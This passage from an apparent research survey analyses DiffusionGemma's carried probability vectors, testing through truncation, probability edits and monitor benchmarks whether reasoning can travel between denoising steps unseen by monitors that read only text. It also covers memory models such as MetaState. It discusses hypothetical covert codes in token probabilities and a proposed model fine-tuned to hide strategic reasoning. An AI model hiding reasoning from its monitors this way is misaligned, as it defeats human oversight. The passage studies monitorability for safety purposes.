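Within a canvas, each step passes on the 256 tokens and the averaged embeddings, one per position, which form the rows of a matrix S. The program computes S from the logits ℓ that the network gives to the 262,000 tokens in its vocabulary, divided by a temperature τ:

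S = softmax(ℓ / τ) · E,

where softmax turns the logits into probabilities and E is the embedding matrix, a table with one vector per token. The embeddings have 740 million parameters in total, so each row of S holds about 2,800 numbers.

The temperature starts at 0.8 and would fall to 0.4 at step 48, the last one allowed. A 60–40 split between two tokens becomes about 62–38 at 0.8 and 73–27 at 0.4. But the average canvas is finished after about 12 steps, when the split would still be about 64–36, so the temperature does little to remove the blends.

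Before the next pass, a small network with 7.8 million parameters transforms each row of S, and the program adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas. Gao rebuilt the model from its published weights and notes in *DiffusionGemma Explained* that this network turns zeros into zeros, so the first pass runs as if there were no self-conditioning.

### Guesses that the canvas doesn't show

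After each pass, the sampler draws a candidate token for every position. It accepts candidates in order of increasing entropy, until the total entropy of those accepted exceeds a fixed limit of 0.1, and writes them on the canvas. The other positions get random tokens.

Suppose a five-token canvas is about to read "The tower is in Paris":

| Position | Candidate | Entropy | Total of lower entropies | Next canvas |
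|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.01 | 0 | The |
| 3 | is | 0.02 | 0.01 | is |
| 4 | in | 0.04 | 0.03 | in |
| 2 | tower | 0.05 | 0.07 | tower |
| 5 | Paris | 0.30 | 0.12 | gravel |

The next pass receives "The tower is in gravel", but the last row of S is still mostly the embedding of "Paris". Someone reading only the canvas would not see that the network predicts "Paris" with about 90 per cent confidence.

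The limit of 0.1 is tight. If the model gave one token 99 per cent probability and another 1 per cent at every position, the sampler would accept only two positions. Across ten benchmarks, Shen and colleagues found that it accepted 5.4 per cent of positions after the first pass on a new canvas, or about 14 of 256. The other 242 received random tokens, while S carried a prediction for all 256.

Acceptance also lasts only one step. The sampler ranks all positions again after the next pass, so a random token can replace one that the network still predicts. The finished text is the network's top predictions on the last pass. Generation stops early when the average entropy falls below 0.005 and the top predictions are the same on two consecutive passes.

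Gao suggests that S also helps the network identify which tokens are placeholders. If the canvas shows "gravel" and S points to "Paris", "gravel" is probably noise. DiffusionGemma's vectors may therefore partly record which tokens to trust, and a log could include this information with one extra bit per position.

### Cutting the vector down

Engels and colleagues changed the logits before the program computed S, using one of two rules. The first keeps the k most probable tokens at each position, and the second keeps every token with a probability of at least p. The tokens they keep retain their exact probabilities, and all the others share the remaining probability equally. If m tokens survive out of a vocabulary of V, each of the others gets the logit

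c = ln( R / (V − m) ),

where R is the sum of e^ℓ over the discarded tokens, with the logits already divided by the temperature.

Suppose the network gives "her" 55 per cent, "his" 30 per cent, "their" 10 per cent and thousands of other tokens the last 5 per cent. With k = 2, the new row is

0.55 · E(her) + 0.30 · E(his) + 0.15 · (average embedding of all other tokens).

The last term is almost the same at every position, so only its size, 0.15, gives the next pass any information. With a threshold of p = 0.03, "their" would be kept too. At most 33 tokens can pass that threshold at one position. If none does, the row becomes the plain average of all embeddings and the guess is lost.

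Engels and colleagues applied these rules at every step and position, without changing how the sampler chose tokens. They tested the model on two programming benchmarks (Natural2Code and LiveCodeBench), math competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and allowed it to write a chain of thought before answering. Scores generally rose as more tokens were kept, and k = 8 or p = 0.03 was enough to match the unmodified model.

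In the earlier formula's notation, let L be a log of the surviving tokens and their probabilities, and let y be whether the answer is right. The experiment suggests that I(y; h | v, L) is small. It doesn't limit I(y; L | v), the amount of information about y that the surviving tokens add to the canvas. This amount could be large, so it matters whether people can understand the log.

### What the surviving tokens were

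Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model wrote up to four canvases for each prompt and used all 48 steps on every canvas. The researchers then compared the surviving tokens with the finished text and assigned each token to the first category that fitted.

| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Final token | the same token ends up at this position |
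| Adjacent token | the same token ends up within 10 positions |
| Similar to final | among the 50 tokens closest in embedding to the final token here |
| Similar to adjacent | among the 50 closest to a final token within 10 positions |
| Other | none of these |

With p = 0.03, more than 85 per cent of the surviving tokens fell into the first four categories, even at the first steps. With k = 8, many more fell into "Other", especially late in the run. By then the network usually puts almost all its probability on one token, and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues still consider these tokens a concern because they can't rule out that the tokens convey hidden reasoning. The threshold rule therefore gives better evidence that the carried vector is readable, since a single setting both preserved the scores and left mostly recognisable tokens.

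The categories are broad. A token is compared with 21 final tokens, the one at its own position and ten on either side, and each has 50 near neighbours, so up to about a thousand different tokens could count as a match. A comma or "the" would often match by chance. Sorting the same tokens against the finished text of an unrelated prompt would show how much of the 85 per cent is due to chance.

The sorting also does not cover the probabilities, which the truncation leaves exact. In principle, a network could use the difference between 31 and 32 per cent to store information that no reader would notice. There is no evidence that DiffusionGemma does this. Rounding the surviving probabilities to the nearest ten per cent and repeating the benchmarks would be a simple way to test for it.

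In the individual runs that Engels and colleagues examined, the extra tokens mostly reflected uncertainty about position. When they asked the model for a function to check balanced brackets, the word "bracket" first had some probability at many neighbouring positions and only later became concentrated at its final positions. They call this token smearing.

A related pattern involves whole stretches of text. In one example, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning. At one step, its predictions were a roughly equal mixture of two versions of the response, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer that shifted all the later text by one position. The model settled on one digit, first 9 and then, once it had worked out the square roots, the correct 8.

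One token per position might be too few when smearing occurs. If two versions of a sentence are equally likely and one is shifted by a position, the top tokens alone could mix words from both. But the two versions here differed only in spacing and a number. Engels and colleagues looked for cases where DiffusionGemma held two sequences with quite different meanings at once, and found no convincing example.

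The vectors can also contain facts about the whole response, such as its length. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model needed only one pass to predict padding, the filler after the end of a text, with near certainty beyond about position 55. The final response was 50 tokens long. The sum of 1 − pᵢ over the canvas, where pᵢ is the probability of padding at position i, estimates the length. When Engels and colleagues varied the number of sentences requested, the estimate after one pass closely followed the true length, even though most of the words were not yet settled.

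### The serial depth figures

Whether the vectors count as readable matters most for opaque serial depth. The ratios of 28.6 and 1.1 given earlier come from upper bounds that Engels and colleagues computed for contexts of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Depth, upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, carried state readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, carried state unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

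The last row assumes 48 steps, but DiffusionGemma usually takes 12 to 16. If nobody could read the vectors, its depth in normal use would be roughly seven to ten times Gemma 4's. The figure doesn't grow with the number of canvases, because only text passes from one canvas to the next.

The absolute numbers are rough. The program that calculates them counts a sorting operation in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The sorting is only for speed and adds no real depth, but counting it helps explain why the 26-billion-parameter Gemma gets a higher figure than the 31-billion-parameter one, at 13,750.

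The ratio of 1.1 applies only to a truncated DiffusionGemma. The released model carries the full vectors, and the benchmarks show only that it can do without the part that truncation removes. A developer who wanted the lower ratio could run the truncated version. This might also save money, since Google DeepMind expects that limiting the sampling calculations to the top k tokens would make the model considerably faster when serving many users, with negligible effect on quality.

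Someone would still have to read the log. At k = 8, it holds 2,048 tokens per step, or about 24,600 for a canvas that takes 12 steps, which is 96 times the length of the finished text. The threshold rule would leave fewer tokens, and a monitor could skip those that match the final text. Engels and colleagues list the amount of reading as a limitation, and they did not run monitors in production.

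### Monitors that read only the finished text

Engels and colleagues also checked whether DiffusionGemma's written reasoning is as useful to a monitor as Gemma 4's. They used Guan and colleagues' open-source tests from 2025, in which a monitor reads the model's chain of thought and answer but not its vectors.

Some of the tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems that can be solved only with certain theorems and check whether the monitor can find one of those theorems in the reasoning. In the last type, the model does something it should not, such as pretending to have read a missing chart, and the monitor has to find evidence of this.

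The two models got similar scores, but the comparison covers only six of the 12 datasets. On five of the others, at least one model did not react enough to the changed prompt to give the monitor anything to detect. On the sixth, the missing chart test, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so it produced no examples of misbehaviour to compare.

DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought on every test. Earlier work found that longer ones are usually easier to monitor, so this difference would tend to lower DiffusionGemma's score. Neither model lets the developer set the length of its reasoning, so Engels and colleagues could not control for length.

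They consider the number of canvases a more serious limitation. Google DeepMind reports that DiffusionGemma, with its chain of thought on, writes about 4,000 tokens per problem on average across seven benchmarks. That is about 16 canvases, and only text passes from one canvas to the next. Like a left-to-right model, DiffusionGemma therefore has to write down any result it will need several canvases later. Reasoning that fits within one canvas doesn't have to be written down and may be much harder to monitor.

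### What the truncation test could miss

The same limitation applies to the truncation benchmarks, though Engels and colleagues mention it only for monitoring. On GPQA, DiffusionGemma writes about 5,600 tokens per question, or 22 canvases. If truncation removed a half-finished result from the vectors, the model could often recompute it in the next canvas from the text so far. The scores would then hardly change, even if the vectors mattered within a single canvas.

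A harder test would use short answers without a chain of thought. DiffusionGemma answers GSM8K problems this way in about 300 tokens each, little more than one canvas, and still gets 95.8 per cent right, so it must do nearly all of the working during denoising. If truncation at p = 0.03 left this score unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence that the few surviving tokens are enough.

Averages can also hide rare failures. If one problem in a hundred depended on the discarded part of the vectors, losing all of those problems would lower the score by one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. Engels and colleagues list finding problems where truncation fails as an open question.

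It is also unclear how far the result will carry over to later models. The researchers attribute much of DiffusionGemma's readability to the formula for S, which pushes the vector towards the embeddings of real tokens. They warn that a different design, or a large amount of reinforcement learning that rewards only outcomes, could make the vectors much more opaque. DiffusionGemma has already had some reinforcement learning, in a stage that also trained it to use fewer steps, so a moderate amount doesn't necessarily make the vectors opaque.

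### One token per position, with a gentler sampler

Scores fell at small k, which could mean that the model needs several guesses per position. Engels and colleagues mention that the network never saw leftover probability spread evenly over 262,000 tokens during training, so the unfamiliar input could also lower scores by itself. The experiment could therefore overstate how much the discarded tokens matter.

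Researchers who repeated the experiment in August 2026 found evidence for this second explanation. When they truncated the vectors to very few tokens, the model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer. They then made the sampler gentler in three ways:

| Setting | Standard | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum steps | 48 | 96 |
| Temperature | 0.8 falling to 0.4 | 1.0 falling to 0.5 |
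| Entropy limit | 0.1 | 0.02 |

With these settings, the model largely avoided the loops and still performed well with only the top token at each position. The researchers concluded that most of the earlier performance loss came from the sampler, and that DiffusionGemma does not need the rest of the distribution for typical reasoning problems.

Loops of this kind can occur without any truncation. Google DeepMind found them in an earlier version of DiffusionGemma that had not yet been trained to use fewer steps. With a maximum of 48 steps, that version would begin a sensible chain of reasoning and then start repeating itself. The repetition lowered its entropy, which triggered the early stop and made the model look efficient. Allowing up to 192 steps improved its scores. The released model still loops occasionally, which Google DeepMind attributes to the small number of steps.

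Truncation may therefore push a model that is sampling quickly into a failure it was already close to. But the replication changed three settings together, and all three contributed to the recovery. A lower entropy limit makes the sampler accept fewer tokens at a time, and a higher temperature keeps the network from committing to tokens too early. Either change could help by stopping loops or by giving the model more chances to rebuild lost information from the canvas.

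Even the top token alone carries information that is missing from the canvas. If the researchers kept its probability, as Engels and colleagues did, each row of S still gives the next pass the network's best guess and its confidence in that guess. In the "Paris" example, the canvas would contain "gravel" while the vector still held "Paris". The replication therefore suggests that a short log, with one token and one number per position, is enough for these problems, but it doesn't show that the canvas alone is enough.

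### Whether extra steps can replace the vector

If a model takes more steps and accepts fewer tokens in each, it can write more of its intermediate results on the canvas. At the extreme, it would accept one token per pass, and every later choice could depend on the visible text. The early version of DiffusionGemma came close to this with 192 steps, which Google DeepMind describes as roughly left-to-right generation in an arbitrary order. The visible tokens might then carry most of the information that the vector otherwise carries, but the model would be slower.

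With its vectors intact, the released model's scores improved steadily up to 48 steps and only a little after that. Doubling the limit to 96 would probably not help it much, so the gain in the replication came mainly from repairing damage caused by truncation.

The best evidence on what the tokens can do alone comes from Shen and colleagues, who were trying to make DiffusionGemma faster. In their method, each pass on the current canvas also gives the next canvas a warm-up step. When the current canvas is complete, the next one takes its place and keeps some or all of what it built up. Shen and colleagues varied what it kept and estimated how many later passes each warm-up step saved.

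| Vector in use during warm-up? | What the canvas keeps | Passes saved per warm-up step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | tokens, vector and step number | 0.54 | 82.70 |
| yes | tokens and vector | 0.41 | 82.69 |
| yes | vector only | 0.32 | 83.93 |
| yes, with all tokens random | vector only | 0.32 | 84.95 |
| yes | tokens only | 0.25 | 83.55 |
| no | tokens only | 0.02 | 84.11 |
| no warm-up | nothing | – | 84.07 |

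Carrying only the vector forward saved more work than carrying only the tokens. The saving was the same when the sampler accepted no tokens during warm-up. In that version, the canvas held only noise at every warm-up step, so a log of the tokens would have shown no progress. Each of those steps still saved about a third of a later pass, so the vector must have carried the progress.

The two rows in which the canvas kept only its tokens differ in whether the network received the vector during warm-up. Each warm-up step saved a quarter of a later pass when the network received the vector and a fiftieth when it didn't, so without the vector even 15 warm-up steps would have saved less than half a pass. The tokens were useful to later steps only because the vector had helped to choose them.

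Accuracy stayed at the normal level without the vector, but this doesn't mean that DiffusionGemma can manage without it, because the model went back to using the vector as soon as the canvas took its place. It then needed about as many passes as if there had been no warm-up. The result does show that a fresh canvas can make up the lost progress. The vector mostly saved computation, as in the recomputation tests on other self-conditioned models, though a benchmark score wouldn't show whether it also steered the model towards one of several good answers.

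Shen and colleagues used the standard entropy limit, so their result doesn't show what would happen with the gentler sampler. The missing experiment would run both samplers with each of three versions of S: the full vectors, the top token only, and zeros. If zeros did as well as the top token under the gentler sampler, the extra steps would be letting the canvas supply the information that the vector otherwise carries. If zeros did much worse, the model would still be relying on a guess that often doesn't appear in the canvas. Testing each of the three sampler changes separately would show which one matters.

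### A 3 that becomes "Gold"

A log of the finished text can also miss information that was readable at an earlier step. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci numbers, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. The correct output for 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 would be 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The task is hard because the model needs 13 to work out 21 but has to write 1Gold instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger left-to-right model, can't do the task without a chain of thought.

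DiffusionGemma sometimes succeeds. In those runs, it often predicted the 3 first, used it to work out the later terms, and changed it to "Gold" once those terms had settled, so the digit does not appear in the finished text. In other runs, "Gold" rose to second or third among the predictions but never to first. Engels and colleagues suspect that an early, confident prediction is hard to undo.

Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms. The order of events fits that claim, but they only observed the predictions and did not remove the digit to see whether the later terms went wrong. The network might also have computed 21 within a single pass, with 13 represented only in its activations. Removing the 3 from both the canvas and S at the right step would test whether it is necessary, and the vector can also be edited directly. They also propose patching activations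 across denoising steps.

Their account follows the network's top predictions, so it also doesn't show whether the digit 3 reached later steps through the canvas or through S. A record of every canvas would include the 3 if the sampler had accepted it; otherwise, the 3 would appear only in a log of the vectors' top tokens.

Sorting tokens by their resemblance to the finished text could easily miss that such a digit matters. The 3 doesn't match "Gold", but its embedding is probably close to those of nearby digits, so it would be classed as "similar to adjacent". It would then count towards the 85 per cent of tokens that look like harmless guesses about the final text, although the answer may have depended on it.

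## DiffusionGemma with its token probabilities edited mid-run

Truncating DiffusionGemma's carried vector can show that the network manages without part of it, but not what the network does with the second- and third-ranked guesses that remain. To find out, the researchers who repeated the truncation experiment in August 2026 changed such guesses partway through a run while keeping the top guess in first place. In one task, the network calculated with lower-ranked guesses, and in another, a low-ranked guess gained probability until it took over the text.

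### A boosted letter below the leader

The prompt asks the model to write any capital letter from A to W, then the letter three places later in the alphabet. DiffusionGemma answers correctly and consistently picks the same pair, such as G and J, but during denoising it gives some probability to other starting letters.

The researchers stopped a run at an intermediate step and gave extra probability to another letter, such as H, in the starting slot. They kept the boost small enough for G to remain the most probable letter. Suppose the network gave G 90 per cent and the edit moved 40 points of that to H. The carried vector for the starting slot would change from

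0.90 · E(G) + …

to

0.50 · E(G) + 0.40 · E(H) + …,

where E(G) is the embedding of G. A log of the top token at each position would look the same before and after the edit.

They then measured what happened to the answer slot one step later. If b is the boosted letter and y is a possible answer, the response can be written as

R(y | b) = average over seeds of [ p_edited(y) − p_unedited(y) ],

where p(y) is the probability of y in the answer slot. Boosting a letter mostly raised the probability of the letter three places after it, while J lost probability. In one run, boosting H changed the top prediction in the answer slot from J to K within a single step.

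Boosting H mainly raised the probability of K. A general disturbance would have spread probability over many letters, so the network must have picked up the H and added three to it. The fall in J's probability means little, because probabilities add up to one and J's was the highest before the edit.

Someone reading only the top token at each position would see G in the starting slot and then K in the answer slot, with no sign of the cause. A log of the top two tokens would include the H and make the change easy to follow. The researchers therefore think that reducing the vector to one token per position would lose information the network uses here.

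### Whether the canvas stayed the same

The visible text may have changed even though G stayed in first place. In Google DeepMind's sampling algorithm, the same probabilities produce both the carried vector and the next canvas, so an edit made before the sampler runs could also change the canvas. With H at 40 per cent, the sampler would draw H instead of G as its candidate in 40 per cent of runs. The edit would also make the slot much more uncertain, so the sampler might reject its candidate and write a random token there.

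Averaging over seeds would hide this problem. If the sampler wrote H on the canvas in some runs, the next pass could infer K from the visible text, and K's average would rise even if the network ignored the vector.

The researchers worked from a saved canvas, which suggests that the next pass received the same tokens with and without the edit. But their description doesn't specify whether the edit could also reach the sampler. In the H example, G was still ahead of H in the blend, so if the network simply added three to every letter, J would have stayed ahead of K. Instead, K ranked first. The network may give a newly boosted guess more weight than its share of the blend, or a changed token on the canvas may have helped K. Comparing the two canvases token by token would show whether any token changed.

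The edited state was unusual because the edit changed only the starting slot. In a normal run, a starting slot split between G and H would probably come with an answer slot split between J and K, but here the vector for the answer slot still pointed to J. The blend of two letter embeddings was itself an ordinary input for this network, since every carried vector is a weighted average of embeddings. However, DiffusionGemma picks G so consistently that it may never give H this much weight without an edit. The experiment therefore measures what the network can do with a second guess, but provides little evidence of how often it does so.

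In *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models*, Bai, Izermine and colleagues (2026) made a similar edit in small continuous models they had trained on mazes and Sudoku. These models pass no sampled tokens between steps, only a table with one number for every vocabulary token at every position, so the canvas can't interfere. The edit removed the support that lower-ranked candidates had built up in the table and left the top token at each position unchanged. The models then recovered fewer correct solutions.

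They also proved a limit on what a reader can predict from a log of top tokens. Let M be the probability the network gives to a lower-ranked candidate minus the probability it gives to the current top token. Suppose M varies over a range of width Ω as the candidate's stored support changes, with the top tokens held fixed. Any prediction of M from the prompt, the time and the top tokens alone must be wrong by at least Ω/2 for some amount of support. For example, if two states with the same prompt, time and top tokens lead to M = 0.2 and M = −0.1, the reader has to make the same prediction for both and will be off by at least 0.15 for one of them.

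The table in a flow model contains a weighted average of all the network's earlier predictions, so a candidate can remain there after the network stops predicting it. DiffusionGemma instead replaces its carried vectors after every pass, so a candidate remains in them only if each new pass predicts it again.

### Several letters at once

The researchers next boosted several starting letters together, again keeping them all below the leader. For each boosted letter, they took the response of its own answer and subtracted the average response of the answers to other possible starting letters. A set of letters counted as a success only if this difference was positive for every letter in it.

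If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, a set of two letters would succeed 25 per cent of the time and a set of three 12.5 per cent. DiffusionGemma succeeded more often than chance. The researchers read this as a sign that the network can do several calculations at once, which is one of the main theoretical advantages of passing vectors instead of tokens.

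The criterion is lenient because a tiny rise counts as much as a large one. The responses are also averaged over seeds, so K and P could both rise on average even if no single run did both calculations. For example, if the researchers boosted H and M, the network might follow only H with some seeds and only M with others. Counting successes separately for each seed would show whether K and P rise in the same pass.

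This is worth checking because similar claims about left-to-right models are in dispute. The Soft Thinking method feeds a left-to-right model a blend of token embeddings in place of a single token, without further training. *LLMs Are Single-Threaded Reasoners* challenges the common belief that this lets a model explore several lines of reasoning in parallel. *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking* examines whether models do so under Soft Thinking and under Coconut, which trains a model to reason with vectors. DiffusionGemma could well differ from models under Soft Thinking because its training included blends as inputs.

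### Why addition worked and multiplication didn't

The researchers found no significant effect when the task was instead to multiply a letter's position by three or to take an absolute value, and they could not easily find similar parallel calculation elsewhere.

They explain the difference by the geometry of addition. Imagine the 26 letters spaced evenly around a circle. Moving three places along the alphabet means turning the circle by 3/26 of a full turn, about 42 degrees. A rotation T is a linear operation, so applying it to a blend gives the same blend of the results:

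T(0.5 · G + 0.4 · H) = 0.5 · J + 0.4 · K.

A network that adds three in this way would process every letter in the blend without an extra mechanism. Multiplying by three would have to turn each letter by a different amount, and no single linear operation on the circle does that. No linear operation computes an absolute value either, because an absolute value sends 3 and −3 to the same answer, while a linear operation sends opposite points to opposite points.

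This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether DiffusionGemma represents letters on a circle. Linearity alone also doesn't rule out the other tasks. The embeddings have about 2,800 dimensions, enough for each letter to have its own direction, so any rule that assigns one letter to another can be a linear operation, in effect a lookup table. A lookup table for "multiply by three" would handle blends as well as one for "add three". The null results suggest that the network doesn't use such a table for multiplication, but they could also have more mundane causes. For instance, only the letters A to H give a product of 26 or less when multiplied by three, so a multiplication task that stays within the alphabet has few starting letters to test.

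### Two sentences competing for one canvas

In the letter task, the researchers supplied the second guess themselves. To find out whether DiffusionGemma makes use of lower-ranked guesses without being pushed, they searched for a prompt on which it does so in an ordinary run. They found one in a request for a word-level palindrome, a sentence that reads the same when its words are in reverse order. Two sentences competed:

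| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal sentence | All | leaves | fall | when | leaves | fall | all |
| Idiom | All | for | one | and | one | for | all |

For the first few steps, the canvas read as the seasonal sentence. The idiom's share of the probability in the contested slots began near zero and grew from step to step until it overtook the seasonal sentence's share, and the text remained the idiom from then on. When the researchers repeated the run and deleted the probability of the idiom's words from a certain step onwards, the idiom did not replace the seasonal sentence.

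Nobody had inserted the idiom, so the network must have produced the low-ranked guess that later became the top guess. Deleting that guess's probability changed the result, so the probability was not just a by-product of the calculation. The palindrome is therefore better evidence than the letters are that the network uses lower-ranked guesses in normal operation. It may also show the network holding two sequences with quite different meanings at the same time, which Engels and colleagues looked for without finding a convincing case.

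The vector probably carried most of the information about the two competing sentences between steps. A 70–30 split between two words has an entropy of 0.61, far above the standard sampler's limit of 0.1, so the sampler would accept at most one such slot per step and fill the others with random tokens. The canvas would contain little of either sentence while their probabilities were close.

However, the seasonal sentence isn't a palindrome, because its words in reverse order are "all fall leaves when fall leaves all". The idiom is a correct answer, so the switch corrected a mistake, and the network could have found that mistake again on every pass from the prompt and its latest prediction. In that case, the idiom's steady rise would reflect repeated checking, not a stored preference that built up over time. Deleting the idiom's words at every later step can't separate these explanations, because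 it removes the guess whether it was remembered or newly computed.

A single deletion would be more informative. If the idiom returned to its previous strength on the next pass, the network could recompute it from what was left. If it had to build up again from near zero, the vector was carrying progress from earlier steps. If it never came back, the answer depended on the history of the run.

As with the letters, it matters where the edit is made. If the deletion also applied to the probabilities that the sampler uses, the idiom's words could not appear on the canvas, and the edit would prevent the takeover whether or not the network read the vector. The experiment also needs a control that deletes the same amount of probability from unrelated words, because both sentences are typical outcomes for this prompt and any small disturbance might switch a run from one to the other.

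Even with these controls, the result would still come from one prompt that the researchers picked because it showed the effect. They describe such cases as rare but don't say how many prompts they tried, so readers can't calculate a rate. One success in five attempts would suggest that lower-ranked guesses often decide the text, while one in five hundred would fit the finding that benchmark scores hardly depend on them.

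### Readable mixtures and opaque content

The researchers conclude that DiffusionGemma's vector holds human-readable mixtures of possible tokens. They found no opaque reasoning, meaning nontrivial calculation carried in the vector in a form people can't interpret. They take this as a sign that such reasoning is fairly hard to learn, at least for models built from an existing text model.

The formula for the vector guarantees part of this conclusion, because a program can always list the tokens and weights in each row, whatever the network uses them for. Suppose a model put 4 per cent on "moss" in an unused slot whenever a half-finished sum came to 12. The vector would still be a mixture of tokens, and a log would show "moss" at 4 per cent, but no reader would guess what it meant. The content is readable only if a person can predict from the tokens' ordinary meanings how later steps will use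 them.

The letter task meets this standard. A person who saw H gaining weight in the starting slot would expect K to gain weight in the answer slot, and it did. The palindrome is harder to read because the vector stores a separate mixture for each slot and doesn't record which words belong together. Bai and colleagues show that such a set of mixtures is mathematically the same as a blend of every sentence the words could form. Two equally likely words in each of the five contested slots give 32 sentences, and each of the two real ones makes up only about 3 per cent of the blend. Here a reader can pick them out because one is a famous phrase. Engels and colleagues expect that it may be hard in practice to connect the guesses at different positions into the alternatives a model was considering.

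The search also favoured readable content. The researchers boosted letters and deleted the words of a known phrase, edits whose effects they could predict. Such edits can't reveal a code like "moss", because nobody would think to make the ones that would expose it. The truncation results partly fill this gap, since any code in the lower-ranked tokens can't have been necessary for the problems that the truncated model still solved. They don't rule out a code in the top tokens or in their exact probabilities.

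One reproducible counterexample would overturn the conclusion. To look for one, an experimenter could boost tokens unrelated to the task, in many slots and combinations, and check whether any of them shifts the answer in a consistent direction by more than a random disturbance of the same size. A blind test would help judge the results. People would see the logged tokens from before and after an edit and predict how the text will change. An edit would count as opaque if it changed the text reliably but people predicted the change no better than chance.

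Tools for reading activations inside a pass might then help explain such a case. The researchers trained probes for 56 concepts on Gemma 4's activations, and the probes largely still worked on DiffusionGemma. They note that other models, such as CODI, already pass vectors that are not clearly mixtures of tokens, though so far without better performance.

Engels and colleagues warn that calling translated vectors "interpretable" risks passing off deceptive or opaque reasoning as harmless. They suggest fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to reason strategically during denoising and hide that reasoning from its final answer. Running the truncation and editing experiments on such a model would show whether they can detect hidden reasoning known to be there. If the experiments missed it, their failure to find any in the released model would be much weaker evidence that none exists.

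## MetaState and Relay, two models given a memory between steps

A DiffusionGemma fine-tuned to hide its reasoning, as Engels and colleagues suggest, would be a positive control because it would definitely contain what a test is meant to detect. LLaDA with its ordinary sampler is the matching negative control.

MetaState and Relay, two research systems from 2026, are the closest existing positive controls because their developers trained vectors to carry information from one denoising step to the next. A good test should detect hidden information in both. But adding a memory can improve a model for reasons unrelated to what the memory holds, so the evidence that these memories matter also needs checking.

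### Three modules around a frozen model

To build MetaState, Xia and colleagues left every weight of LLaDA or Dream unchanged and added a memory of 64 slots, each a vector of 1,024 numbers. The memory has the same size however long the text is. It holds about 65,000 numbers, a sixteenth of what LLaDA's last layer computes for a canvas of 256 tokens. Three small networks connect it to the frozen model, and each denoising step uses them in turn:

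1. The Injector writes the memory into the model's input. Every position on the canvas reads from the slots by attention and adds the result to its token embedding. The first pass skips this, because there is no memory yet.
2. The frozen model runs as usual, and the sampler commits tokens.
3. The Mixer reads the model's last-layer activations. Here the slots send the queries, so each slot can collect information from the whole sequence.
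4. The Updater merges what the Mixer collected with the old memory s:

s ← (1 − z) ⊙ s + z ⊙ s̃,

where s̃ is the proposed new content, z is a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The gates start training near 0.5. A gate that stayed there would halve the weight of old content at every step and leave 3 per cent after five steps. A gate of 0.05 would leave 19 per cent after 32. The memory can therefore keep something for a whole block, whereas DiffusionGemma replaces its vectors after every pass.

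Xia and colleagues trained the modules on 50,000 conversations. For each conversation, they ran a warm-up pass on a fully masked response and then four more passes, revealing some of the true tokens after each. They backpropagated each pass's errors through the memory to the earlier passes that had written it, so the modules learned to store information useful to later steps. On LLaDA, the modules have 51 million parameters, about 0.6 per cent of the model.

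### Gains with several possible causes

The table gives percentage scores without and with MetaState. "Base" models have had no training to follow instructions, and MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 78.5 → 79.5 | 36.8 → 37.8 | 37.2 → 39.6 | 26.0 → 32.2 |
| Dream-Instruct | 74.8 → 78.1 | 45.0 → 46.6 | 56.1 → 59.8 | 51.0 → 55.0 |
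| LLaDA-Base | 67.4 → 77.9 | 28.8 → 37.0 | 33.5 → 39.6 | 25.6 → 33.0 |
| Dream-Base | 73.7 → 76.7 | 37.6 → 46.4 | 54.9 → 59.2 | 52.6 → 53.6 |

Every score rose with MetaState, although both sides of the comparison used Fast-dLLM's cache and so already carried some state between steps. The base models gained most, but the added memory may not be the reason. The modules were trained on conversations, so they may simply have taught the base models to write answers the way an instruction-trained model does. With one sampler setting, MetaState reduced LLaDA-Base's passes per GSM8K problem from 154 to 100, close to the 101 that LLaDA-Instruct takes without it, and raised its score to nearly the Instruct model's level.

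Xia and colleagues tested this explanation on the Instruct models by training LoRA, which makes small adjustments to a network's own weights and adds no memory, on the same 50,000 conversations. On Dream, the memory was clearly better than LoRA, scoring 78.1 against 76.0 on GSM8K and 59.8 against 55.5 on HumanEval. On LLaDA, it was ahead by only 0.3 points on GSM8K (four problems) and 0.6 points on HumanEval (one problem). They did not report the same control for the base models, where it matters most.

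The gain for LLaDA-Instruct on GSM8K is also too small to measure reliably. It averaged 0.76 points across several random seeds, less than the variation between seeds, while Dream-Instruct's gain of 3.45 points was about four times the variation. LLaDA-Instruct on GSM8K is therefore a poor choice for trying out a test for hidden information if the test relies on final accuracy.

A better setting for this test might be Dream-Instruct with blocks of 128 tokens instead of the usual 32. At that size, the plain model falls to 52.0 on GSM8K, while the model with MetaState scores 74.8. Because the gap is large, removing the memory should have an obvious effect if its content matters.

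A link between steps that people can read may also provide part of the benefit. In Soft Diffusion, the next pass receives a blend of likely token embeddings in place of each mask, much as in DiffusionGemma. Averaged over the eight Instruct results, the plain models scored 50.7, Soft Diffusion 52.6 and MetaState 53.6. However, the Soft Diffusion score uses the best of six settings for each benchmark, and averaging over all six reduces its gain over the plain models from 1.9 points to about half a point.

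MetaState seems to help LLaDA find answers sooner as well as keep them. In the 256-step diagnostic that showed LLaDA losing right answers, MetaState raised the share of problems solved at least once from 46 to 55 per cent over the first 85 steps. The gap between problems solved at some point and problems solved at the current step stayed at 14 points over those steps and narrowed only later in the run.

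### Why LLaDA did worse than with no memory at all

In the most striking experiment, Xia and colleagues set the previous memory to zero at every step, a variant they call "without recurrence".

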